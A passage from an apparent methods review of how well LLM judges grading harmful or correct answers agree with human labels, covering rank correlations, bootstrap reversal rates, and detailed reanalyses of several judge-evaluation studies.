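| Model C | 20% | 32% | 10% |
| Rho and tau | | 1 | −1 |
| Pearson's r | | 1 | −0.98 |
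| Mean absolute error (points) | | 15.3 | 6.0 |
| ICC | | 0.22 | −0.43 |

Judge Y has the lower mean absolute error even though it ranks every pair of models the wrong way round, because its rates are all close to the human average and so none is very far off. Judge X has the higher rho and tau, but these don't reflect that it more than quadruples the safest model's rate. The ICC is poor for both judges, and it can't show by itself whether the level or the order of the rates is wrong.

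The ICC also depends on how much the models' true harm rates differ. If judge X had the same error rates but graded models with true harm rates of 5%, 40% and 90%, its ICC would be 0.92, but its mean absolute error would still be 12.7 points. A high ICC on models with very different harm rates is therefore weak evidence that a judge measures absolute harm rates accurately.

Li and colleagues found that changing only the grading scale can change absolute agreement. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Each group's average score was highly reliable on every scale, but agreement between the groups was highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on the 0–10 scale.

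### What a handful of models can establish

With two models, rho and tau can only be +1 or −1, and a judge that guessed would get +1 half the time. With three models, rho can be +1, +0.5, −0.5 or −1, and a random order would agree perfectly one time in six.

With six models, rho must reach about 0.89 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level in a two-sided test, so the judge can swap at most two separate pairs of neighbouring models. A third swap lowers rho to 0.83, and random orders produce a rho at least that far from zero 5.8% of the time. Tau is stricter and allows only one discordant pair out of 15. Passing either test shows only that the judge does better than chance, which is a low bar for a safety evaluation.

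The judge in the first table falls far short of this. There is a 36% chance that a random order would agree with the humans on at least 9 of the 15 pairs. The judge's rho of 0.26 has an approximate 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to 0.9, so the judge might be excellent or might rank models almost backwards. A rho of 0.26 would be clearly different from zero only with about 60 models. The study in the next section reports rho values of 0.26 and 1.0.

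That interval treats the six models as a random sample of all the models the judge might grade, which suits a claim that the judge ranks models well in general. A hospital choosing among exactly these six is instead concerned with the error that comes from estimating each harm rate from a limited number of answers. Suppose two models have true harm rates of 4% and 6%, and each gives 200 answers. Even if every answer were labeled correctly, the models would be ranked in the wrong order about 15% of the time and tied about 6% of the time.

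This noise affects the human ranking too. If the judge and the humans label different answers, noise in both rankings lowers the correlation, and even a perfect judge would often score below 1. If they label the same answers, a perfect judge would score exactly 1, but both rankings could still be wrong about which model is safer.

Rho and tau also depend on how much the models differ. Almost any judge can tell a model that refuses everything from one that refuses nothing, so including a few extreme models raises both measures. Developers more often need to compare two similar versions of a model. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual tests of judges differ substantially from this use, and tests judges on pairs of systems closer in capability.

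### Reversal rates for pairs of models

A more informative report gives a reversal rate for each pair of models, which researchers can estimate with a bootstrap. They draw requests at random from the test set, with replacement, until they have as many as in the original. They then recalculate the judge's harm rates for the two models and check whether the order is the opposite of the human one. They repeat this about 1,000 times and report the share of repeats in which the order was reversed. Each time a request is drawn, both models' answers to it are included, so a request that is difficult for both models does not add spurious noise to the comparison.

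For example, the judge might reverse the order of models A and B in 2% of repeats and the order of models C and D in 41%. These rates show a buyer which pairs to distrust, whereas a tau of 0.8 doesn't. A later section gives reversal rates measured on HarmBench.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) did something similar for answer quality. It used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Five judges gave their own verdicts on 4,000 of these comparisons, which covered nine models. For each pair of models, Han and Kim drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 of a judge's verdicts and counted how many samples favoured the same model as the full set of human votes. They called a pair stable if at least 95% of samples did so at one of those sizes. The last column below covers the 23 pairs with a clear human preference.

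| Judge | Rho | Tau-b | Pairs that were not stable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 1 of 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.97 | 0.89 | 1 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 6 of 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 8 of 23 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.22 | 0.17 | 16 of 23 |

Opus 5.5, with a tau-b of 0.67, failed to recover the human preference reliably on a third of these pairs. A judge with a tau-b of 0.67 puts four more of the 36 possible pairs in the wrong order than a judge with 0.89. Han and Kim found that random mistakes could explain every judge's tau-b, so with nine models, tau-b alone could not show whether a judge was biased or just noisy. A closer look did reveal bias. For example, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 both ranked the older Claude Opus 4 fourth, while human voters put it seventh.

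The two larger Claude judges agreed with voters less than the small one did. But voters' preferences don't measure correctness, and larger models may apply different criteria. GPT-6 Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may partly explain its poor result.

A bootstrap needs human labels to show whether the judge's ranking is right. Vossler and colleagues point out that resampling captures sampling noise but not uncertainty about the judge's quality. Without human labels, a judge that consistently over-flagged the safer model would look very reliable.

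### Answers, models or model-by-task cells

A correlation also depends on what counts as one observation. It shows whether the judge and the humans agree about which answers are worse if each observation is an answer, or which models are worse if each is a model. Some studies instead correlate cells, each of which is one model's harm rate on one type of request.

The correlation over cells can be high even when the model ranking is completely wrong. In the invented table below, each entry gives the human harm rate followed by the judge's.

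| Type of request | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Copyright | 2% / 6% | 4% / 4% | 6% / 2% |
| Harassment | 12% / 16% | 14% / 14% | 16% / 12% |
| Hacking | 22% / 26% | 24% / 24% | 26% / 22% |
| Fraud | 42% / 46% | 44% / 44% | 46% / 42% |
| Average | 19.5% / 23.5% | 21.5% / 21.5% | 23.5% / 19.5% |

Rho is 0.89 over the 12 cells but −1 over the three models. The correlation over cells is high mainly because the judge correctly finds more harmful answers to fraud requests than to copyright requests. A standard significance test would also treat the cells as 12 independent observations, although there are only three models.

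A judge can also agree poorly on individual answers and still rank models well, because many errors average out. In Han and Kim's study, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a kappa of only 0.30 with individual votes but a tau-b of 0.89 over models. A single user's vote is noisy, which lowers kappa more than tau-b.

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) found a similar contrast in a test of social harm. Three judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) graded 11 models' answers to 901 socially sensitive prompts for bias, fairness, ethics and factual reliability. Pairs of judges agreed only moderately about which prompts had produced a given model's worst answers, with an average tau between 0.46 and 0.70 depending on the pair and the type of harm.

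The model ranking was much more stable. It was based on each model's average score on its worst 5% of prompts, with the three judges' grades combined. Removing GPT-5.1 from the panel left the order unchanged. Removing either of the other two judges gave a tau of 0.89 with the original ranking, which means only 3 of the 55 pairs of models changed order.

The models' scores were also far apart, ranging from 1.7 for the safest to 8.4 for the most harmful. When Abhishek and colleagues resampled the prompts, they could clearly separate 80% of the pairs of models. The rest were mostly pairs of models ranked close together.

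This stability is weaker evidence for the individual judges than it seems. Each comparison was between the full panel and two of its own members, so the two rankings shared most of their data. Abhishek and colleagues did not compare one judge's model ranking with another's, and without human labels they could not detect a mistake that all three judges shared. SHARP also reports a Kendall's W of 0.18, but this treats the 901 prompts as the raters, so it measures agreement between prompts, not judges. The low value means that different prompts put the models in quite different orders.

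The choice of observation matters just as much when a study compares two conditions. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) studied software that turns compiled programs back into source code. The resulting code is usually hard to read, so a language model rewrote it to make it clearer. A judge model and one human volunteer rated 20 functions before and after rewriting on a scale from 1 to 5.

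| Overall usefulness | Original | Rewritten | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human | 3.00 | 4.25 | 1.25 |
| Judge | 1.30 | 4.75 | 3.45 |

The human and the judge both preferred the rewritten code, and rho between their ratings was 0.77. But the judge's gap between the original and rewritten code was 2.8 times as large as the human's, mostly because the judge rated the original much lower than the human did. Either set of ratings would lead a developer to keep the rewriting step, but if the human's were closer to the truth, a developer who relied on the judge would greatly overestimate the benefit. Errors in graded scores can stretch a gap as well as shrink it, whereas errors in harmful-or-safe labels can only shrink it if the judge's error rates are constant.

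The rho of 0.77 measures agreement over 40 ratings of individual pieces of code, not agreement about the two conditions. A rho computed over the two conditions could only be +1 or −1. The 0.77 may also be a poor measure of agreement within each condition. If two raters both placed all 20 rewritten functions above all 20 originals but ordered each group of 20 at random, their expected rho would be 0.75, assuming no ties. For structural clarity, where both raters saw a smaller difference between original and rewritten code, rho was only 0.37.

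Asjad recommends checking judges against people on the size of effects as well as on ranking. This comparison can't establish which of the two effect sizes was right, because the volunteer had no experience of reverse engineering, and when they rated four pairs a second time, the new ratings differed from the old ones by almost a full point on average.

### Scoring judges by how well they rank

Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, tested how well judges rank models. They had 48 judge set-ups score the answers of 63 models to 500 instructions, then compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's. Eight set-ups were reward models, which are trained to score answers. The other 40 were ten general-purpose language models, each used with four judging methods. As in Han and Kim's study, the reference was human preference, so the results may not apply to judging harm.

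The best set-up, Qwen2.5-72B with a five-step verbal scale, had a tau of 0.83, which means it ordered about 9% of pairs differently from the reference, Chatbot Arena. Some of this disagreement may arise because Chatbot Arena's users voted on different requests from the ones the judges saw.

Gera and colleagues also compared the judges' win rates with the human ones. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which one model beats another. Across judges, tau was closely related to how often the judge picked the right winner of a pair (r = 0.96). Tau was almost unrelated to the squared error in the win rates (r = −0.19), so how well a judge ranked models gave little indication of how accurate its win rates were.

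The main reason was what Gera and colleagues call decisiveness, a judge's tendency to favor the stronger model more often than people do. When human voters preferred one model about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. This makes the judge's win rates wrong without changing the order of the models. More decisive judges also tended to rank models better (r = 0.55).

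Gera and colleagues measured favouritism separately. For each model, they averaged the difference between the judge's win rates and the human ones, after correcting for decisiveness, then measured how much this average varied between models. This variation is the equivalent of differential error for preferences, and judges with more of it tended to rank models less accurately (r = −0.56). Most judges shared some favourites; for example, many ranked Athene-70B first.

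Larger judges did not consistently rank models better. When asked for a score from 0 to 100, Llama 3.1 judges with 405, 70 and 8 billion parameters had taus of 0.81, 0.80 and 0.67. When the score came from the probability that the judge would answer "yes" when asked if a response was good, the taus were 0.67, 0.77 and 0.74. With this second method, the largest judge came last under all four ways of combining its scores into a ranking.

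## One study with judges of three sizes and human labels

In *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) graded the same answers with three Qwen2.5 judges of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters (3B, 7B and 14B) and compared the grades with human labels. According to the paper, the 14B judge corrects the smaller judges' overestimates and still ranks prompts within a model in the same order. The data partly support the claim about overestimates but barely test the claim about order.

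### The retrieval experiment

Yu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether language models that look up documents before answering can resist false claims in those documents. They wrote six four-turn conversations on subjects such as vitamin D supplements, cryptocurrency and security logging, and planted misleading statements in 30% of the documents. In the third turn, the user points out that the sources conflict and asks which are right. In the fourth, the user asks for a decision, such as whether to put all their retirement savings into cryptocurrency.

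The study also tested added instructions in the prompt for the last two turns. One, "Uncertainty-OK", tells the model to express uncertainty when the evidence conflicts. Another, "Reconcile-First", tells it to identify the contradictions first. Each combination of model and prompt produced 216 fourth-turn answers, all from the same six conversations.

The 3B judge did most of the grading. It scored each answer from 0 (safe) to 3 (severe), and a score of 2 or 3 counted as dangerous. To check the judges, human annotators labelled 194 answers from six target models. Two annotators independently labelled 45 of these and agreed on whether the answer was safe or dangerous in 96% of cases (kappa 0.73).

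### Fewer false alarms, but still twice the human rate

The first four rows of the table come from the paper. The last three are calculated from its figures.

| | 3B judge | 7B judge | 14B judge | Humans |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harm rate | 41% | 55% | 32% | 15% |
| Judged ÷ human rate | 2.8 | 3.7 | 2.1 | |
| False-positive rate | 38% | 50% | 24% | |
| Kappa with human labels | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.38 | |
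| Dangerous answers caught | 17 of 29 | 23 of 29 | 23 of 29 | |
| Safe answers flagged | 63 of 165 | 83 of 165 | 39 of 165 | |
| Youden's index | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.56 | |

The paper does not give the judges' sensitivity, but the formula for the judged harm rate can be solved for it:

*s* = (*q* − *f*(1 − *p*)) / *p*

For the 3B judge, the estimated sensitivity is (0.41 − 0.38 × 0.85) / 0.15, or about 0.58. The same calculation gives 0.83 for the 7B judge and 0.77 for the 14B judge. These estimates are rough because dividing by 0.15 magnifies the rounding in the published rates. Working with whole-number counts is more precise. The human rates for the six target models imply 29 dangerous answers out of 194, and for each judge only one pair of counts then fits all the published figures. With those counts, the sensitivity is 59% for the 3B judge and 79% for both the 7B and 14B judges.

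The 7B judge's harm rate was further from the human rate than the 3B judge's was. The 7B judge caught 6 more dangerous answers but wrongly flagged 20 more safe ones. Its kappa and Youden's index were slightly higher than the 3B judge's, so by those measures it was no worse at telling dangerous answers from safe ones.

The 14B judge did better than the 7B judge only because it raised fewer false alarms. Both caught 23 of the 29 dangerous answers, but the 7B judge flagged 83 of the 165 safe answers, while the 14B judge flagged 39. This is the study's best evidence that a larger judge can help, since the differences in false-positive rates are too large for chance to easily explain. The sensitivities are less certain because they are based on only 29 answers. Their 95% confidence intervals are about 41% to 74% for the 3B judge and about 62% to 90% for the other two, so the data can't establish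 that the larger judges miss fewer dangerous answers.

The 14B judge's harm rate was still 17 percentage points too high, compared with 26 points for the 3B judge, so about two-thirds of the error remained. Of the 62 answers that the 14B judge flagged, the annotators considered 39 safe. The judge agreed with them on 77% of all answers, while labelling every answer safe would have produced 85% agreement. Agreement also improved less on the full 0-to-3 scale, where kappa was 0.17, 0.20 and 0.24 for the three judges.

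### Discussing a danger and recommending it

Yu and colleagues attribute the false alarms mainly to the judges treating safe discussions of risk as dangerous. In an invented example, a user asks how much vitamin D to take. The model mentions a document claiming that high doses are harmless, adds that others warn of kidney damage, and advises the user to see a doctor before exceeding the usual dose. A person can see that the advice is cautious, but the judge may flag the answer because it discusses a dangerous dose.

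All 43 false positives in *SARSteer* come from the same mistake. In each case, the target model clearly refused and then explained the danger, gave advice on prevention or suggested a legitimate alternative.

In the retrieval study, the difference in instructions may have contributed as much as the judge's size to its disagreement with the annotators. Under the annotators' guidelines, discussion of a risk was safe unless the answer recommended or normalised the dangerous action. The judge's prompt has no such rule. It defines a score of 2 as "harmful advice, misinformation, or unsafe recommendations" and includes a question about whether the answer spreads misinformation. An answer that repeated a false claim from the documents but recommended the safe option could therefore be dangerous under the judge's prompt and safe under the annotators' guidelines.

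*Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) shows how such a mismatch can look like judge error. Selvam and Ghosh planted a false claim in source passages, had three models answer questions from the altered passages, and then had the same models judge the answers against the originals. The automatic labels recorded only whether an answer had adopted the planted claim, but the judges looked for any factual error. Refusals, statements that the evidence was insufficient and reports of a conflict made up less than a fifth of the answers but 176 of the 209 apparent false positives. Human reviewers examined 25 of these and found no real false alarms. In most cases, the judge had correctly identified a different error.

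Nobody did the same review for the retrieval study, so it is unclear how many of its false positives are mistakes and how many come from the wording of the prompt. The 3B and 7B judges agreed with each other (kappa 0.31) more than either agreed with the annotators. A shared weakness or a shared prompt would explain this.

A judge can do much better with a prompt that covers these cases. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) told its judge that refusals, corrections and broad discussion without usable detail were safe. The judge wrongly flagged 6 of 258 safe answers and missed 3 of 366 harmful ones. However, the judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, was far larger than any of the three Qwen judges, and the answers concerned different requests. One of the paper's authors supplied the reference labels, though without seeing the judge's. The result shows that a low false-positive rate is possible, but not whether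 the prompt's wording or the stronger model produced it.

Giving the 3B judge the annotators' rule about risk discussion would have been an easy way to distinguish between the two explanations. The 14B judge's 24% shouldn't be taken as a fixed property of the model, since Qwen2.5-14B had a false-positive rate of 77% in *AICompanionBench* (2026), which tested judges on conversations with AI companions.

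### The ranking of target models

The 3B and 7B judges both ranked the six target models poorly, with a reported rho of 0.26 against the human ranking. The paper gives no rho for the 14B judge, so it does not show whether the larger judge ranked the models better.

Even the reported 0.26 is doubtful. The paper lists human and judged harm rates for each model, apparently using the 3B judge:

| Target model | Answers | Human harm rate | Judged harm rate |
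|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24 | 25.0% | 41.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 60 | 18.3% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40 | 15.0% | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 | 10.0% | 36.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 24 | 8.3% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 6.2% | 12.5% |

These rates give a rho of 0.14. The judge puts 7 of the 15 pairs in the wrong order, all of them among the ten pairs without GPT-4o. Its largest error is on Llama-3-8B, which it ranks as the most dangerous and the annotators rank as the second safest.

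The human ranking is not very reliable either. Llama-3-8B's human rate is based on 2 dangerous answers out of 24, and GPT-4o's on 1 out of 16. A few more dangerous answers in either sample could have changed the order considerably.

The choice of answers matters too. In a second round of labelling, Yu and colleagues sampled 50 conversations per model from four of the models, all with the baseline prompt, which has no added instruction. The 3B judge's rates here cover all 216 fourth-turn answers per model.

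| Target model | Human harm rate | 3B judge's harm rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 67% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 6% | 18% |

The 3B judge now orders five of the six model pairs correctly, for a rho of 0.8. It swaps only the two Qwen models, whose human rates are too close to separate with 50 answers each. Mistral-7B, the second most dangerous model in the first human sample, is the safest in this sample.

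A likely reason is that the first sample mixed turns or prompts in different proportions for each model, so its ranking would partly reflect which situations the models were in. The second comparison is fairer because it holds the situation fixed, but a random order of four models would do at least as well one time in six. The two samples therefore don't establish whether the 3B judge ranks models well or badly.

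### A perfect correlation from two prompts

The claim that the 14B judge preserves the order of prompts within a model rests on a rho of 1.0. Yu and colleagues had the 14B judge rescore Qwen2.5-7B's answers under only two prompts, the baseline and Uncertainty-OK, so the only other possible value was −1. This rho compares the 14B judge with the 3B judge, not the annotators, so it would have been 1.0 even if both judges had ranked the two prompts in the wrong order.

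The harm rates themselves are more informative. The paper has human labels for four comparisons with the baseline prompt, but the 14B judge scored only the first.

| Target model and added prompt | 3B judge | 14B judge | Humans |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Uncertainty-OK | 67.1% → 35.2% | 44.8% → 28.4% | 15% → 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Reconcile-First | 67.1% → 50.0% | | 15% → 10% |
| Llama-3-8B, Uncertainty-OK | 39.4% → 47.2% | | 11% → 13% |
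| Mistral-7B, Reconcile-First | 18.1% → 56.5% | | 6% → 5% |

For the first comparison, the paper reports that Uncertainty-OK reduced danger by 48% according to the 3B judge, 37% according to the 14B judge and 33% according to humans. The human figure appears to be a mistake, because a fall from 15% to 8% is a reduction of 47%, and the paper's detailed results give 46.7% for Uncertainty-OK and 33.3% for Reconcile-First. With the human figure corrected to 46.7%, the 3B judge's estimate of the relative reduction almost matches it, and the 14B judge's is further away.

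That doesn't make the 3B model the better judge. The danger rate fell by 32 percentage points according to the 3B judge, 16 according to the 14B judge and 7 according to humans. With constant error rates, the judges would have found a smaller drop than humans did, but both found a larger one.

### Why constant error cannot explain the 3B judge's rates

If the 3B judge had made errors at the same rates as on the 194 labelled answers, a human rate of 15% would have produced a judged rate of about 41%, but the judged rate was 67.1%. Even if the judge had flagged every dangerous answer, along with the same 38% of safe ones, the rate would have been only 0.15 + 0.38 × 0.85, or about 47%. Sampling noise in the human rate is unlikely to explain the difference. If the true rate were 36%, about the highest consistent with 4 dangerous answers out of 25, the same calculation would give only 60%.

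The judge must therefore have flagged a larger share of safe answers here than in the calibration sample. The rates in the table also limit how large that share could be. Under the baseline prompt, the judge flagged 67.1% of answers, but only 15% were dangerous. At least 52.1% of all answers were therefore false alarms, and since 85% were safe, the false-positive rate was at least 61%. Under Uncertainty-OK, the judge flagged 35.2% of answers and 92% were safe, so even if every flag was a false alarm, the false-positive rate was at most 0.352 / 0.92, or 38%.

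So if the human rates are roughly right, the added prompt reduced the judge's false-positive rate as well as the true harm rate. The two happened to fall in similar proportions, which is why the 3B judge's relative reduction matched the one in the human labels. If the judge's error rates had stayed constant, it would have reported only a small fall, from about 41% to 40%.

The 14B judge's results are closer to what constant error predicts. Its error rates in the calibration sample imply harm rates of 32% for the baseline and 28% for Uncertainty-OK. Its actual rates were 44.8% and 28.4%, so only the baseline rate was much higher than expected. These rates were about 3 times the human rate for the baseline and 3.6 times for Uncertainty-OK, compared with 2.1 times in the calibration sample, so dividing them by 2.1 would not have recovered the human rates.

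The same problem affects the paper's finding that danger rises with the size of the target model. For Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the harm rates were 55%, 67%, 87% and 94% according to the judges, and 18%, 15%, 22% and 24% according to the human labels. The two largest models had the highest rates in both cases, but the gap between the smallest and largest models was 39 points with the judges and 6 points with the human labels.

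Yu and colleagues also changed the judge at the last step. Because of memory limits, they graded the 32B model with the 7B judge, which had raised more false alarms than the 3B judge in calibration. The 7B judge rated 94% of the answers harmful, while humans rated 24% harmful. It must therefore have flagged at least 92% of the safe answers, far above the 50% in the calibration sample.

### The prompt that looked dangerous for Mistral-7B

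The 3B judge failed most seriously on Mistral-7B. Under Reconcile-First, the harm rate it reported rose from 18.1% to 56.5%, while the human rate stayed about the same (6% and 5%). A developer who relied on the judge would have rejected the prompt as a serious hazard. By the same reasoning as before, the judge's false-positive rate rose from at most 19% to at least 54%.

The Reconcile-First instruction suggests why. It tells the model to begin by identifying contradictions, and the share of Mistral-7B's third-turn answers that acknowledged a conflict rose from 12% to 97%. Many fourth-turn answers probably also discussed the dangerous claims at length, and the judge tends to misread such answers.

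The human labels contradict the size of the increase the judge found. If the judge had been right, about 14 of the 25 answers in the human sample would have been dangerous, but the annotators found one or two. The difference between 6% and 5% in the human labels is far too small to show that the prompt made Mistral-7B safer, although the result is often described as a reversal.

One of the paper's appendix tables gives a baseline of 33% for Mistral-7B instead of 18.1%, but 18.1% matches the average of the detailed results. The increase is large from either baseline, and the annotators did not see it.

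The same prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's judged harm rate from at most 0.5% to 38.9%. Yu and colleagues suspect that language about risk inflated this increase too, though they think harm probably did rise. The paper has no human labels comparing the two prompts for GPT-4o-mini, and Mistral-7B's result is a good reason to doubt the judge.

### How far to trust the human rates

The human rates for the prompt comparisons are also inconsistent with the stated sample sizes. The paper gives a sample of 25 answers per group, so every rate should be a multiple of 4%, but it reports rates of 5%, 6%, 10%, 11%, 13% and 15%. The stated total of 150 answers would cover six such groups, but the table has seven. The baseline rates are the same as those from the second labelling round, so the paper may have reused them, but 15% is also impossible with that round's 50 answers.

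The results for larger Qwen models contain a more serious conflict. The annotators reportedly found that the 32B model acknowledged the contradiction in 11 of 25 conversations, and 10 of those ended in a dangerous recommendation. The harm rate would then be at least 40%, but the paper reports 24%. The figures for the 7B and 14B models conflict in the same way. For Qwen2.5-7B, the counts imply a harm rate of at least 28% based on human labels, but the paper reports 15%.

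These discrepancies make the human rates unsuitable for estimating the size of any effect. With 25 answers per group, the improvement from Uncertainty-OK amounts to about two fewer dangerous answers. Chance could explain a fall from 15% to 8% even with 100 answers per group. The evidence against constant error is more reliable, because it holds even if the baseline rate for Qwen2.5-7B was 28%. The finding that the 3B judge greatly exaggerated the danger of Reconcile-First for Mistral-7B is also more reliable.

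The 14B judge raised far fewer false alarms than the two smaller ones, which is a good reason to prefer it on this kind of material, but the study doesn't justify treating its harm rates as accurate. The only direct evidence on ranking comes from one pair of prompts for one model, and the 3B judge already agreed with the annotators about which of those prompts was safer. Mistral-7B's 432 answers under the baseline and Reconcile-First prompts would have been a more useful test because the 3B judge went badly wrong on them, but the 14B judge did not grade them.

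## Other tests of larger and smaller judges against human labels

The best-known evidence that a judge can rank models correctly even when its scores are wrong comes from trivia answers rather than harm. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had thirteen judges mark nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions as correct or incorrect. Eleven of the judges were language models and two were simple programs, one of which accepted any answer that contained a listed reference answer.

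People found this task easy. Three annotators marked the same 1,200 answers, and each agreed with the majority on about 98.5% of them, so a single person marked the rest. The paper measures agreement on individual answers with Scott's pi, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but estimates chance agreement from the two raters' pooled labels. The last three columns below are calculated from the paper's table of scores. The nine models form 36 pairs.

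| Judge | Scott's pi | Average distance from human score (points) | Largest distance (points) | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.88 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 2 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.88 | 2.7 | 7.5 | 2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.77 | 3.7 | 14.0 | 4 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.74 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 2 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.69 | 9.7 | 18.3 | 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 10.1 | 18.3 | 3 |
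| String matching | 0.64 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 1 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.59 | 13.3 | 26.3 | 4 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.47 | 15.2 | 24.5 | 3 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.26 | 9.9 | 17.3 | 7 |

The three judges with the highest pi came much closer to the human scores than most other judges. Thakur and colleagues put these three judges' errors at up to 5 points, but both 70B judges in the top rows overrated one target, Llama-2 13B chat, by more than that. The choice of judge affected the order of the models much less than their scores. String matching was almost 15 points off on average but put only one pair of models in the wrong order.

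Over all nine models, Spearman's rho is 0.98 for string matching, 0.93 for Mistral 7B and 0.97 for Llama-3 70B. The paper instead reports averages over five random draws of six models, which are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.93 respectively and make the small judge look better at ranking than the large one. The data therefore show that a small judge can rank these models nearly as well as a large one, but not that it ranks them better.

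Some of the remaining swaps mean very little, because human annotators gave three of the nine models scores of 72.75%, 72.25% and 71.75%, and each of these models was only two correct answers from the next.

### Errors that all point the same way

Thakur and colleagues explain the result by consistent bias, meaning that a judge errs in the same direction for every model. Mistral 7B overrated all nine models by 5 to 18 points, and string matching underrated all nine by 10 to 22 points.

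Gemma 2B lacked this consistency. Its average distance from the human scores was almost the same as Mistral's, but it overrated some models by up to 17 points and underrated others by up to 16. As a result, it put seven pairs of models in the wrong order and ranked GPT-4 Turbo fourth, although people rated it best.

The paper also estimates how lenient each judge is. It assumes that a judge grades an answer accurately with some probability and otherwise guesses, with a tendency to guess "correct". The formula for the first probability is the same as Youden's index. The estimates are 0.87 for Llama-3 70B and 0.70 for Mistral 7B. They imply that Llama-3 70B accepted about 12% of wrong answers and Mistral about 26%.

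The best and worst targets were 35.5 points apart under human marking. The gap between the same two models was 35.75 points with Llama-3 70B as the judge and 27.25 points with Mistral.

The bias was not perfectly consistent, even in the better judges. Most of them had trouble scoring Llama-2 13B chat. People accepted 56.5% of its answers, but only one answer in 400 matched a reference exactly, which suggests that the model added extra words to its answers. Mistral overrated it by 18 points and ranked it above two models that people had scored higher. Llama-3.1 70B overrated it by only 8 points but still ranked it above the same two models, because it scored the other models almost exactly right.

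The judges also often accepted incomplete answers, which the human guidelines counted as wrong. In a sample of answers from one target, GPT-4 Turbo rejected only 34% of incomplete answers and Llama-3 70B only 23%, although both rejected more than 96% of answers that named the wrong person or thing. Borderline cases are much more common in harm judging, where a model may give partial help with a dangerous request and there is no reference answer to compare it with. Harm judges' errors are therefore probably less consistent across models than those of the trivia judges.

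### Where a larger judge stops helping

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 judges, including 43 open models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters. The judges and three trained annotators compared 1,994 answers with reference answers and gave each answer full, half or no credit. Most of the questions were about the contents of documents.

The study first required a judge to reach a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average scores, and 36 judges did. It then required the judge's average kappa with the individual annotators to be about as high as the annotators' kappa with one another, which was 0.80. Nine of the 36 judges failed this second test, including GPT-4o, which had a correlation of 0.82 and a kappa of 0.73. These nine broadly agreed with people about which answers were better but did not give the same scores often enough.

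The exact pass mark is somewhat arbitrary, because it rests on the spread of only three human kappas. The kappas themselves are more useful:

| Model family | Kappa with human annotators, from smallest judge to largest |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 3B: 0.626; 8B: 0.730; 70B: 0.798; 405B: 0.790 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B: 0.560; 12B: 0.686; 27B: 0.812 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B: 0.532; 32B: 0.753; 72B: 0.785 |
| Qwen3 | 4B: 0.749; 14B: 0.705; 30B: 0.780 |
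| gpt-oss | 20B: 0.765; 120B: 0.756 |

Among small judges, size clearly helps. No open judge with 8 billion parameters or fewer passed both tests, and the smallest Llama, with 1 billion, agreed with people no better than chance. Beyond roughly 30 billion parameters, the gains mostly disappear. The 405B Llama did no better than the 70B one, and Gemma 3, with 27 billion, scored slightly higher than either. With about 2,000 answers, differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may well be noise. The gains stopped at about the same size when Gera and colleagues had Llama 3.1 judges rank models with scores from 0 to 100.

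*Judge's Verdict* can't show whether any of its judges would rank target models correctly. It calculates correlations over individual answers, which came from only four models. It also gives no average score per judge, so a low kappa could mean that a judge is too strict, is too lenient or makes scattered mistakes.

Model family made a large difference among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with kappa ranging from 0.532 for Qwen2.5 to 0.730 for Llama 3.1. A fiftyfold increase in parameters, from the 8B Llama to the 405B one, added only 0.06. Release date mattered too, as the 4B Qwen3 judge easily beat the 7B Qwen2.5 judge. In the trivia study, Llama-3.1 8B was much closer to the human scores than Llama-2 70B.

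### Two 235B judges that behave differently

Judges from different families still differ in many ways at once, so it is cleaner to compare two judges that have the same size and base model but different training. A hospital study by Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, includes such a pair. It tested six open judges with 24 to 235 billion parameters on German medical documents, using reference labels from clinical experts.

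The two largest judges were the Instruct version of Qwen3-235B, which answers directly, and the Thinking version, which reasons at length first. With a prompt that spelled out detailed rules, Instruct found 90% of the errors that experts considered serious in letters written for cancer patients, and Thinking found 62%. Instruct's scores for report summaries were also closer to the experts', with an average error of 1.02 points on a 5-point scale, compared with 1.30 for Thinking. However, Thinking was more accurate on yes-or-no questions about stigmatising language under two of the prompts.

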